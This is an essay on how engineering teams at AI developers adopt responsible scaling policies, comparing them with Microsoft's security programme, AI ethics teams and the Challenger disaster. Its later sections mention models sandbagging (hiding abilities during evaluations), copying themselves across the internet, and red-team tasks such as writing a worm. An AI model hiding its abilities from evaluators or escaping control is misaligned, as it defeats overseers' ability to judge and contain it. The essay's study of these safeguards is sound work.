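# How engineering teams in AI companies adopt responsible scaling policies

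## What a scaling policy asks of an engineering team

A responsible scaling policy is an AI developer's public commitment not to train, use or release a model whose dangerous abilities exceed a stated level unless stronger safeguards are in place. "Scaling" means building ever larger models with ever more computation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy in September 2023 and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It built on an idea introduced that year by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are similar policies. By December 2025, twelve developers had published scaling policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

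### The if-then structure

At its core, a scaling policy requires a developer to meet a safeguard standard (a stated set of protections) if a model reaches a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability). Evaluations test for that ability and provide evidence of whether the model has reached the threshold. A gate is a point that the model may not pass until a test or protection is complete. Gates can fall during training, before internal use, or before release.

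One threshold in the second version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A model with that ability needs the deployment and security protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The deployment protections must withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The security protections must keep criminals, terrorists and corporate spies from stealing the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but they do not have to stop a state programme aimed specifically at Anthropic. A second threshold, for models that could automate the work of a junior AI researcher or greatly speed up AI progress, requires at least the security protections. Which engineering teams have work to do therefore depends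 on which threshold a model crosses.

Anthropic's staff must also show that a model falls short of the threshold. If they cannot, the company acts as though the model has crossed it, so an inconclusive test has the same effect as a positive one. The more worrying error is a test that fails to draw out what the model can do and wrongly clears it.

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) state this logic more formally in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. A developer first sets the level of risk it will tolerate. It then pairs a measurable sign of danger, such as a score on hacking tasks, with a measurable strength of protection, such as the share of attacks that its filters stop. Any two of these quantities determine the third. They complain that no AI developer states its tolerance explicitly, so outsiders cannot check whether a given safeguard is strong enough for a given threshold.

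Policies also differ in content. All twelve in METR's comparison include safeguards for deployment, but only nine define capability thresholds and only eight give conditions for halting development. The other four state no condition under which pre-training engineers must stop a training run.

Someone still has to decide whether the "if" condition has been met, and informed people can disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July 2026 models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Five days later, according to a stock-market filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic declared its threshold for AI-accelerated research met because of what it expected from future models.

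### The teams and their new duties

Pre-training engineers run the long first phase of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Under a scaling policy, they have to track how far the new model has advanced beyond the last one the company tested. When it has advanced far enough, they have to hand over a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) for testing. They also have to be ready to pause training. In 2024, Anthropic committed to pausing any run whose model matched or exceeded one that needed ASL-3 security, until that security was in place, and to warning its teams that such pauses could happen.

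Reinforcement learning engineers then train the model by trial and error on automatically scored tasks. Their improvements also count toward reassessment, because six months of accumulated fine-tuning triggers a new assessment even if nobody has pre-trained a new model. Evaluators also need these engineers to produce a version of the model that follows instructions and uses tools well but rarely refuses. If a model declines to discuss pathogens, evaluators learn little about what a thief could get from it after removing the refusals.

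Several teams handled evaluation at Anthropic. The company's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) names the Frontier Red Team, Alignment Science and Finetuning teams, along with an Alignment Stress Testing team whose job includes challenging the other teams' conclusions.

The misuse team, then called Trust and Safety, builds classifiers, which are smaller models that score users' requests and the main model's answers for signs of misuse such as weapons work. It also watches for jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its restrictions, and patches them. Inference engineers, who run the model for users, have to build those classifiers into the system that handles live requests. In October 2024 Anthropic planned to have them score each answer while the model was still producing it, to keep the delay small. Product managers can no longer set a launch date alone. They also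 have to account for every way customers reach the model, including other companies' cloud platforms, where the safeguards may differ.

Of a scaling policy's requirements, security changes other teams' daily work the most. Anthropic expected ASL-3 to mean "changing every aspect of employees' day-to-day workflows", largely because it considered a compromised employee device its greatest risk. Under the controls it planned, an engineer who needed model weights would request temporary access, give a reason, confirm with a hardware key and wait for a colleague to approve. Work computers would run only approved software, and the security team would review infrastructure changes. Anthropic reported that staff responded well to two-person approval because they already reviewed one another's code, but this is the company's own assessment, made before most of the controls were in place.

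A Responsible Scaling Officer approves training and release decisions jointly with the chief executive, interprets ambiguous wording in the policy, and receives staff reports of non-compliance.

### One model's passage through a gate

In 2024, Anthropic's main trigger for a full round of evaluations was a model reaching four times the compute (the amount of calculation used in training) of the last tested model, even if training was still under way. The October policy used "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms, but the example below leaves those gains out.

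Suppose a new model will use eight times as much compute as the last tested one, with sixteen weeks of pre-training followed by six weeks of reinforcement learning. Without any gate, it would reach users in week 22. Suppose the evaluators cannot rule out that it has crossed the weapons threshold, and nobody has prepared the ASL-3 safeguards. Every duration in this example is illustrative except the month between trigger and decision, which was Anthropic's own target.

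| Week | What happens | Who waits for whom |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The run passes four units and pre-training engineers save a checkpoint | Evaluators wait for a low-refusal version from the reinforcement learning team |
| 8–12 | Evaluators test the checkpoint while training continues | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer wait for the evaluators' report |
| 12 | The threshold remains in doubt; training stops at six units | Pre-training waits for security |
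| 17 | The security half of ASL-3 is ready and training resumes | Reinforcement learning waits for pre-training |
| 21 | Pre-training ends | Product waits for reinforcement learning |
| 27 | Reinforcement learning ends | Product and inference wait for the misuse team |
| 30 | The classifiers withstand attack by testers | Product waits for executive approval |
| 31 | Release | |

The model arrives nine weeks late. The security pause accounts for five of those weeks, the classifiers for three and the final approval for one. Testing adds no delay because training continues during it, and the 2024 policy did not require engineers to stop. Continuing saves time but is somewhat less cautious, since the run gains another two units of compute before the test results are available.

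The evaluations can be hard to finish within the month. Question-and-answer tests are quick to run but provide little evidence about real-world danger. Trials that compare people using the model with people using a search engine provide more, but take much longer. Automated tasks, in which the model acts on its own, need isolated computers and people to check what it does. The evaluators must also argue that they have covered the likely routes to harm, and forecast how much better the model would score after more training.

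That forecast matters more than its place in the procedure suggests. If the evaluators had cleared the checkpoint at four units, the finished model at eight would have had only twice the compute of the last tested one. The policy as written would not then require a second full assessment, unless six months of fine-tuning had accumulated or the Responsible Scaling Officer ordered one. Anthropic described these forecasts as informal estimates.

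The two halves of ASL-3 delay different teams. Training can resume once the security half is in place, since a model that nobody outside can reach is mainly at risk of theft. Release requires both halves and a follow-up assessment showing that the model does not need a stronger standard. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer could instead approve interim measures that gave equal assurance, such as blocking certain answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, the policy called for withdrawing a deployed model or, if security was inadequate, deleting its weights. Anthropic expected to need such steps rarely.

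Most of the nine weeks depends on when the safeguard work began. If the security and misuse teams had started in week 0, both would have finished by week 18, the run would not have paused, and the model would have reached users in week 23. Campos and colleagues recommend starting early, with risk modelling, thresholds and predicted safeguards all settled before the final training run. But engineers may then spend months on protections for a threshold the model never reaches, which will concern a manager with a product to ship.

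### Publication and adoption

After a company publishes a scaling policy, its teams adopt it over months, if at all, by changing what they do. In a 1977 article on formal structure as "myth and ceremony", the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the standard account of how an organisation's practice can differ from its formal structure. They argued that organisations take on the structures that others expect of them because doing so brings legitimacy. Where those structures get in the way of the work, managers keep the structures but shield the work from them, which scholars call decoupling. At an AI developer, decoupling might mean evaluations that start after the launch date is fixed, or reports that executives approve without any prospect of refusing.

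A missed requirement is not in itself decoupling. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it admitted to finishing one round of evaluations three days late, which showed that somebody was comparing the work with the rule. But a company can also close a gap between the two by changing the rule. Anthropic lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six because the shorter one had pushed teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical post, called the new wording weaker. The company's reason and the criticism can both be right, so a good compliance record is weak evidence of adoption unless one also knows how the policy's text has changed.

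Engineers who see a gap can leave, or stay and complain. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman's book on organisations in decline, calls these options exit and voice. Loyalty inclines people towards voice, and a credible threat of exit makes voice more effective. Anthropic's 2024 policy let staff report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protected them from retaliation, and gave them a route to the board for complaints about the officer. It also ruled out contracts that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns, so people could still speak up after leaving. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) relies more on periodic risk reports and a roadmap of public goals. It also added a recipient for staff reports who is outside the officer's line of command.

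Few people outside a company can watch its engineers at work, but adoption leaves traces:

- Schedules change. Plans set aside time for evaluations, and dates move when safeguards are late. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company had put back pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards, according to a Reuters report, The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*.
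- Staff numbers shift, though a percentage can mislead. In May 2024 Anthropic put about 8% of its employees on security-adjacent work. Its October policy expected ASL-3 security to take roughly 5–10%, a range the company was already in. Both figures are its own.
- Access rights narrow. Engineers lose standing permission to reach the weights and gain a queue for temporary permission. Logs would show this clearly, but only to insiders and auditors.
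- Reports accumulate. Capability reports and completed safety goals are easy to count; Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists an automated system for attacking its own safeguards as complete in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target, though the company marks its own work. Non-compliance reports are harder to read. A year with none could mean that everyone followed the policy, or that nobody dared to write.
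- Launches wait. This is the costliest trace and so the hardest to fake, but companies delay products for many reasons, including bugs and a shortage of chips. Amodei described the six-week delay as a voluntary step that no incident had prompted, which makes it better evidence of his priorities than of a gate at work. A stronger case would be a finished product that stayed on the shelf because an evaluation had come back unresolved.

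## What earlier safety programmes in software and AI ethics showed, 2002 to 2023

Two decades before the first scaling policy, Microsoft tried to make thousands of engineers put security ahead of new features. The people who ran that programme wrote most of its history, but a US government board later gave a much harsher account of its results. AI ethics teams, which many technology companies set up in the late 2010s, had a similar job with far less power.

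### Microsoft stops work on Windows

In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread across computers running Microsoft's web server software. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's chairman, emailed all full-time staff a memo headed "Trustworthy computing". He called this the company's highest priority and told staff to choose security whenever it conflicted with a new feature. The Register printed the memo in full in *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) and questioned whether it was a public-relations smokescreen. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) proposed judging Microsoft by what it delivered.

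Microsoft's engineers had started this work before Gates wrote his memo. Late in 2001, the team finishing one component of the company's new .NET software platform stopped all other work until it was satisfied with the component's security. Steve Lipner, Microsoft's director of security assurance, told David Stevenson of CODE Magazine that his group had adopted the same plan for Windows and that senior managers had approved it in December. Michael Howard, who co-wrote the manual *Writing Secure Code*, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that he presented at a two-hour meeting with Gates on security flaws that December. The memo therefore gave the chairman's backing to a method that one team had already tried. Lipner thought that the other development groups would not have followed without it.

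In the last week of January, about four of Lipner's colleagues trained all 8,500 people who contributed to Windows, in repeated sessions in a 950-seat room. Programme managers, developers and testers took different courses. On 1 February they all stopped their normal work, as the outside analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported at the time. For two months they looked for ways an attacker could get in, reviewed old and new code, attacked the product themselves, and cut back the features that ran by default. A developer had to sign off every file in Windows, so that the company could ask why if a flaw surfaced later. By the middle of the year, the teams behind Office, SQL Server, Exchange and several other products had held their own halts of one to two months each.

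Lipner put the effort at 1,400 to 1,500 work years, according to MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec* (2002), which matches 8,500 people working for two months. A financial vice-president estimated the cost at about $100 million. Lipner thought that was low, and he was probably right, since it comes to only about $70,000 per work year. Microsoft elsewhere gave the figures as more than 11,000 engineers and ten weeks. By either account, the company took most of its Windows workforce off the next version for about two months.

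### A review before every release

A halt like this is a one-off. To make the work routine, Microsoft built the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of security tasks for each stage of making a product. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe it as follows:

- At the planning stage, a central security team assigns the product team an adviser, known inside Microsoft as the "security buddy", who stays with the product until release.
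- During design, engineers list what an attacker might want, how he could reach it and what would stop him. This is threat modelling, which the security team considered the most valuable part of the whole process.
- While writing code, engineers run automatic scanners, feed the program malformed input to see whether it breaks, and review one another's work.
- Once the product is functionally complete, the team spends a period on security alone, including a review of old code carried over from earlier versions.
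- Two to six months before completion, the central team conducts a Final Security Review.

The final review begins with a questionnaire and an interview. The reviewers check whether the product withstands attacks recently found against similar software, and for a major release they try to break into it. They also reopen every bug that was first recorded as a security problem and later reclassified as harmless. This requirement is sensible because reclassifying a problem is the easiest way for a team with a deadline to avoid fixing it.

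Every product under the SDL had to undergo the review, but Lipner and Howard call it "not simply a pass/fail exercise". It gave the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack. If the reviewers found a pattern of flaws, the proper response was to fix the earlier stage that had let them through. A scaling policy's gates are stricter as written, though executives make the final decision in both cases.

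Microsoft took years to follow Gates's email with a mandatory rule. Lipner recalls in Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL* that senior leaders authorised the SDL around 2004. By March 2005 it was mandatory for about 90% of products, Howard told Naraine (2005) in *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*. The first products to go through the complete process came out in late 2005, nearly four years after the email. Microsoft listed them as Visual Studio 2005, SQL Server 2005 and a test version of BizTalk Server 2006.

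Lipner (2019), in *Lessons Learned About Building Secure Software*, says engineers went along with Microsoft's security programme because the security team concentrated on helping developers rather than measuring their compliance, and because developers accepted that security mattered. But in 2005 Howard described the yearly training as "absolutely mandatory" and said that Microsoft tracked attendance up to the vice-presidents. Product teams also had security metrics, and executives were to receive the totals. The security team's help probably worked better because managers also tracked attendance and results.

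The results were encouraging but hard to interpret. Naraine reports that Microsoft issued 62 security bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for its successor, Windows Server 2003. Lipner and Howard compared the first year after each release and counted only the more serious bulletins. But bulletins cover only flaws that somebody found and Microsoft announced, so the count depends on how hard people looked as well as on how many flaws there were. There was also no comparable product that skipped the new process. Lipner and Howard thought it was too early to make conclusive claims.

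In July 2003, about three months after Windows Server 2003 went on sale, Microsoft patched a critical flaw that it had missed during the two-month halt. A Microsoft director called the miss "a process issue" in eWeek's *Critical Flaw Leaves Windows Server 2003 Vulnerable* and said that the company was updating its code scanner to catch the problem. The following month the Blaster worm exploited the same flaw, which also affected older versions of Windows, as RCPmag's *Blaster Worm Exploits RPC DCOM Vulnerability* (2003) reported. A safety programme can learn from a miss if it traces the miss to a step in its process.

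### How the programme weakened

Ten years after the memo, Dark Reading's *Making Windows Secure From The Ground Up* (2012) conceded that what had seemed like marketing had become a sustained programme. Two years later, Microsoft reorganised the Trustworthy Computing group, which was in charge of the programme. It cut an unspecified number of the group's posts as part of a plan to shed 18,000 jobs, and put the security and privacy teams in separate business groups, according to *How Reorganization Might Change Microsoft's Security Strategy* (Lemos, 2014). Some security experts worried that Microsoft was downgrading security.

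Microsoft's *Looking forward trustworthy computing* (2014) argued the opposite, that the change would mean faster decisions and greater accountability. The group moved into the cloud engineering division but kept company-wide charge of the SDL, and Microsoft expected it to work more closely with the engineers there. Both views are reasonable, because a safety group inside an engineering division hears about plans earlier but also answers to managers whose products it reviews. No public evidence shows that the reorganisation caused what happened nine years later.

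In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary. They had obtained a Microsoft signing key, a secret number that lets its holder forge proof of identity. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) found that Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft stopped replacing keys by hand in 2021, after the practice led to a large outage, but had not finished the automatic system that was meant to take over. It also had no alarm for keys that were too old. A separate error let the key, which was meant for consumer accounts, open business and government accounts.

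The board, made up of government officials and private experts, concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It quoted Gates's 2002 memo and found that the company had drifted away from it. As evidence, the board cited controls that other cloud companies had and Microsoft lacked, though it relied partly on those companies' own briefings for this. It also noted that the US State Department, a customer, detected the intrusion before Microsoft did, and that Microsoft left an inaccurate explanation of the theft on its website for six months, correcting it only after the board had asked repeatedly.

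Most of these failures arose in running a live service. The SDL's strongest check came shortly before release, but leaving a key in use a year too long does not trigger a release review. A scaling policy built around new models likewise misses safeguards that weaken between releases, such as access permissions or a filter that users have learned to evade.

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the board was still investigating, and went further after the report. Microsoft's *Security above all else* (2024) again put security ahead of all other features, and tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on security plans and milestones. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Secure Future Initiative report*, security also became part of every employee's performance review, and senior leaders had to assess progress weekly and update the board of directors quarterly.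 In *Securing our future*, Charlie Bell (2024), who ran security at Microsoft, put the work so far at the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers, a measure of effort rather than safety. Linking pay to milestones gives executives a reason to care about security, but it rewards them for completing a plan that their own company wrote.

### Ethics staff without authority

Lipner's group had a chairman's memo, a mandatory process and a place in the release schedule, but the people technology companies hired to work on AI ethics in the late 2010s usually had none of these. Three interview studies describe their work.

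"Owning Ethics" (2019), by Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd, draws on a small set of interviews with "ethics owners", the people in Silicon Valley companies whose job was to handle ethical problems. To be heard, they had to make arguments that fit three beliefs common in the industry: that talented engineers are the best judges of what to build, that technical tools can solve social problems, and that a company can do only what the market will reward. They could get a checklist or a software tool approved fairly easily, but had much more trouble arguing that the company should give up a profitable product.

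For "Where Responsible AI Meets Reality" (2021), Bogdana Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. Most said their companies acted on harms after outside pressure, such as bad press or the prospect of regulation. Staff often did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and it rarely counted towards their bonuses or promotions. They wanted support from leaders and a clear way to raise problems with people senior enough to change a launch.

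*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), by Sanna Ali and colleagues, draws on about two dozen interviews with ethics workers and finds decoupling between company policies, daily practice and results. The study explains how launch incentives produce this decoupling. A product team's success depends on shipping and on figures such as user growth, so an ethics worker who requests a delay is asking the team to accept an obvious setback for a benefit that is hard to measure. She has no formal power to insist and must rely on persuasion and personal standing. Frequent reorganisations break up the relationships she has built, and she has to start again with a new manager.

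Staff who raise problems without much institutional support put their careers at risk. Ali and colleagues call them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they have to campaign for their cause inside the company. The risk can be greatest for people from marginalised backgrounds, whose interests AI ethics work is often said to protect.

All three studies are based on interviews with people who cared about ethics and agreed to talk, and they mostly lack the product managers' side. They can show how an objection fails but not how often. Still, researchers working separately over four years heard much the same complaints, so a few bad employers are unlikely to account for them.

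### How an exception becomes the standard

Ethics workers knew that they were losing arguments. The normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat as normal what their own standards once ruled out, is harder to notice. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing seven people.

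The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber rings that sealed the joints between sections. By design, hot gas was never supposed to damage them. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it did. Vaughan found that engineers and managers then went through a sequence that they would repeat for years:

1. A flight produced a sign of danger, such as a damaged ring.
2. Staff formally acknowledged that the risk had risen.
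3. Engineers studied the damage and found a margin of safety, since the ring could lose more material and still seal.
4. Managers formally accepted the risk.
5. The next shuttle flew and came back safely.

Each safe return became evidence for the next launch decision. Engineers compared new damage with the damage that earlier flights had survived, rather than with the original requirement that there be no damage. On the night before the disaster, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against launching in the cold. NASA managers challenged their data, and the engineers' own managers overruled them. By then, anyone who wanted to stop the launch had to prove it was unsafe.

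Vaughan found that hardly anyone broke the rules. Staff held the reviews, signed the papers and believed the risk acceptable. More paperwork would not have helped, because the existing paperwork made the exception official. Microsoft's handling of its signing key looks like a milder case. The pause in replacing keys began as a sensible reaction to an outage, and nothing bad happened for two years. The match is only partial, because the Cyber Safety Review Board did not use Vaughan's term and its report does not show whether anyone at Microsoft reviewed the pause and accepted it again.

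### What these cases predict for scaling policies

If Microsoft's experience is a guide, a scaling policy changes engineering work once managers stop or postpone other work to make room for it. If they introduce a policy without providing staff time or slack in the schedule, evaluations will probably be late and safeguards hurried. Full adoption will probably take years, even with strong backing. The 2026 halts in AI companies can be compared directly with the Windows halt in 2002.

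Microsoft also made its largest efforts after attacks. The 2002 halt followed two worms, and the 2024 measures followed a break-in. Scaling policies are meant to make companies act before an incident, but this history suggests that companies will still tighten their practice most after one.

Vaughan's work implies that small exceptions will do more damage than open violations. A company might shorten a test period once because a launch is urgent, see no harm, and plan the next launch around the shorter period. The warning sign is an exception with no end date. Anthropic requires staff to show that a model is below a threshold, which puts the burden of proof on those claiming safety, as NASA's managers did not. This protection lasts only as long as the standard of proof stays fixed.

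Judging by the interview studies, evaluators and safety staff who can only persuade will be overruled when their concerns conflict with launch dates, and some will resign or speak publicly. A Responsible Scaling Officer with a formal say over releases should do better than an ethics owner, provided the chief executive is willing to accept a refusal.

The comparison is weak in several places. Microsoft dominated personal-computer software in 2002 and could stop development for two months without losing many customers, whereas an AI company's rivals may release a better model in that time. Microsoft's paying customers were also demanding safer software. A scaling policy mostly protects people who never bought the product, so a company has less commercial reason to keep to it. However, many people joined AI companies such as Anthropic because they worried about catastrophic risk, so they may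 need less convincing than Windows developers did.

The largest difference from scaling policies is that Microsoft got regular feedback. Outsiders found flaws in Windows every month, so Microsoft could count them, patch them and see whether its process was improving. The disasters that scaling policies aim to prevent may happen once or never, so a company that weakens its safeguards can go for years without a bad result, as the shuttle programme did. A company also cannot patch model weights after someone steals them.

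## The first policies at Anthropic and OpenAI, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic published its rules before it had worked out how to follow them, unlike Microsoft, whose engineers had a working method before their chairman wrote his memo. Anthropic's first RSP, which took effect on 19 September 2023, compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's first year under its policy was mostly practice, because it had not yet trained a model that it thought needed the stronger safeguards.

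### Who wrote the policies and who could stop a launch

Anthropic named no individual authors for the RSP. The policy followed a framework that Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was developing with ARC Evals, soon renamed METR. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for substantial advice. The policy's safety levels are modeled on the ones laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic's board had to approve every change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in Anthropic and elects some of its directors.

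The 2023 rules required staff to test a model at every fourfold increase in effective compute and to stop work if the result was bad. The tests had to trigger a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase away from real danger. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could therefore be scaled up fourfold before the next and, in theory, still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

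If a test gave a warning before the stronger security was ready, engineers had to pause training while the company judged the risk. Staff could replace a test that had proved too cautious, but the board had to approve the change before training resumed. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down access to the weights, and the chief executive and the head of information security would help decide whether to delete them.

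At first, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer had to make sure the company kept its commitments and report any deficiencies to the board and the trust each quarter, but no one person had a written veto over a launch. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post for the first year while also serving as chief technology officer, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, when Anthropic also gave the Responsible Scaling Officer a formal say over releases alongside the chief executive.

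OpenAI divided the work differently. A new Preparedness team, led by the MIT professor Aleksander Madry, was responsible for developing the policy and running the evaluations. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI staff reviewed the results and made recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he appointed, then decided, and the board could reverse his decision. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four areas: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and acting autonomously. Its policy allowed the release of only those models that rated medium or lower with safeguards in place. Release deadlines soon put pressure on the testers, whose results the advisers, the chief executive and the board all relied on.

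### The case for a gate

The ethics workers Ali and colleagues interviewed had to ask product teams for delays that those teams had no reason to want. A gate, which keeps a model off sale until its safeguards work, is supposed to change this. The people who want to sell the model then need the safety team to finish, so they have a reason to lend that team engineers and computing time.

Nick Joseph was one of the group that left OpenAI to start Anthropic, and he ran the team of more than 40 people that pre-trained its models. He had not designed the RSP, but his training runs had to comply with it. In an interview on 30 May 2024 with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he argued that the policy put safety teams under the same pressure as product teams, because the company would lose revenue and users if safeguards were unfinished. He also liked that, under the policy, Anthropic judged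 safety work by whether it succeeded, rather than by how much the company had spent or how hard anyone had tried.

Joseph thought a second advantage was that people could agree on a conditional rule without agreeing about the danger. An engineer who thinks models will never help anyone build a weapon can still agree with a worried colleague that any model which does should have strong protections, since she doesn't expect the rule to apply. Joseph thought this had made scaling policies easier for other large developers to adopt, though he admitted that some sceptics still saw no point in discussing the matter.

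Joseph's evidence that the gate had changed behaviour came mostly from Claude 3, released by Anthropic in March 2024 and the first model to go through the whole process. Staff had to create many of the tests as well as run them. They asked the model multiple-choice questions relevant to biological weapons, and compared people using Claude with people using a search engine. They also set it tasks such as planting a flaw in popular open-source software, stealing the key to a paid account, and writing a worm that could spread to undefended machines. Because the tests had to happen partway through training, Joseph's team planned the run around them to avoid having to stop because the tests weren't ready. Capabilities teams, whose usual job is to make the models better, also worked hard on the evaluations. About once a week, somebody from a safety team asked Joseph when the company would reach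 ASL-3, because their deadline depended on when the models reached that level of ability.

This shows that the policy had entered the planning of training runs, which the ethics workers Ali and colleagues studied rarely achieved. No launch yet depended on safety work, so it is not evidence that product teams pushed for that work when one did. Joseph was confident all along that Claude 3 was not catastrophically dangerous, and part of him found the exercise "kind of silly", but he valued it as a rehearsal at a time when mistakes would do little harm. The weekly question shows only that the safety team felt the pressure. A team under the same pressure as a product team may work faster, but it may also be tempted, as product teams are, to call unfinished work finished.

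### Objections to it

The incentive argument depends on safety work being the easiest way to satisfy the policy. A company can also test less thoroughly, interpret vague terms in its own favor or amend the policy. Rob Wiblin pressed Joseph on all three when he interviewed him for 80,000 Hours.

Wiblin's main concern was that Anthropic's own employees decided what the policy's wording meant and whether a test result was good enough. For example, Anthropic had promised security that would make theft of the weights "unlikely" for non-state attackers and impossible for states without "significant expense". Joseph called the criticism valid and agreed that the policy relied on people interpreting it in good faith. He pointed to some checks, including a team that reviewed whether colleagues had done the evaluations properly, protection for whistleblowers, and public discussion. But he thought strict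 requirements would ultimately need regulation.

Wiblin compared the arrangement to a company auditing its own accounts, which the law does not allow large companies to do. Joseph said he would also feel more comfortable with an outside judge, but that there was none that everyone trusted. Accountancy has established rules and a profession that knows them, but in 2024 nobody could certify that a model was unable to copy itself across the internet.

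Joseph thought his colleagues should put numbers on acceptable risk among themselves, such as a 1% yearly chance that someone steals the weights. He worried that if such a number were made public, people would assume it had been calculated, when it was really the judgement of security experts. Wiblin conceded that a number would not restrain a company acting in bad faith, which could claim to be below it. But he thought it would let outsiders argue about whether the company was accepting too much risk, which they cannot do with a word like "unlikely".

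Joseph's greatest reservation about the RSP was weak elicitation, meaning that testers fail to draw out an ability the model has. "No negative result is final," he said, because a better researcher might succeed tomorrow. He wanted Anthropic's best researchers to work on this because they know how to get the most out of a model, though a positive result would delay their own model. Future models might also hide what they can do, which is known as sandbagging. Joseph hoped that weaker models would try this first and fail, warning the company in time, but he did not claim to be sure.

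The sixfold buffer was meant to allow for some of these errors. Wiblin relayed a criticism from Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, who thought the buffer was too small because a model's ability at a particular task can improve suddenly. Joseph replied that the improvement from Claude 2 to Claude 3 had been bigger than the gap the policy allowed between tests, so staff tested more than once per generation. He thought the size of the gap was a matter of judgement, and neither he nor Mowshowitz had data that could settle it.

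The most common objection among Wiblin's followers on Twitter was that Anthropic could simply drop the policy when it became expensive. Joseph answered that the board had formally passed it, and that anyone who wanted to ignore it would need the agreement of the board, the leadership and the staff. He said his own team would refuse if he told them to train a model in breach of the RSP. Wiblin was not reassured, because of what had happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within a week after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board's formal authority had not been enough to overcome opposition from employees and investors. In December 2023 OpenAI published the Preparedness Framework, which made the board the last safeguard.

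Both men drew on the fact that a company cannot easily act against most of its staff. This supports a scaling policy while the staff want to keep it, but would work against the policy if they came to think it was ruining the company.

Wiblin's hardest case was security at Anthropic's higher safety levels. Anthropic expected these levels to require protection from state hackers, and admitted that this would probably need research breakthroughs. A company that reached such a level first would face a pause of months or years while competitors carried on. Joseph said that Anthropic should then pause, put all its effort into security, and explain the pause to governments and other companies. Asked about the pressure to weaken the policy instead, he answered that "people don't need to follow incentives". That may be true of the people he worked with. But the case for gates began with the claim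 that they make good behaviour profitable, and here, where the stakes are highest, he was relying on people to act against the company's commercial interest.

### What Anthropic built around the policy

Ten days before that interview, Anthropic published its reflections on putting the RSP into practice. It mostly described ordinary management of the problems that arise when many teams have to follow the same rule.

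The work involved teams for evaluation, fine-tuning, security, misuse and compliance, and each depended on the others. Anthropic therefore built up a central Responsible Scaling Team to track what each team needed from the others. It also found that strong executive support was essential, as Lipner had found at Microsoft, because safety work competed with other priorities for people and time. By October 2024 Anthropic was advertising for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the teams.

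Every employee received the evaluation reports and a quarterly update on progress towards future safeguards. Anthropic did not say why, but the repeated questions Joseph got from a safety colleague about ASL-3 suggest that teams needed to follow each other's progress. Teams preparing safeguards need to know how fast the models are advancing, and teams training models need to know whether the safeguards will be ready. The company also invited staff to criticise the policy, partly because employees from varied backgrounds might find faults that its writers had missed, and partly to make staff feel that the policy was theirs.

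Evaluators who conclude that a model is safe give the company the answer it would like. To counter this, Anthropic asked its Alignment Stress Testing team to challenge the evaluations, the safeguards and how the company carried out the policy. The team's members were still employees, but they did not have to defend their own work. After the Claude 3 tests, the team wrote up its concerns about weak elicitation, which Anthropic showed to the board and summarised in a report to the US Department of Commerce.

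The last channel let staff who feared the consequences of speaking up report anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer that the company was not following its policy. Anthropic set this up early, having promised it only by the time it reached ASL-3. Reports about senior management went to a member of senior management, a weakness the October revision addressed by letting staff report to the board instead. In *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*, an online discussion of the post, readers welcomed the channel but wanted to see its rules. One suggested, as a compromise, that an outside auditor read the rules and publish an opinion on them. Another asked whether employees could report to governments, which would matter most if the company itself were the problem.

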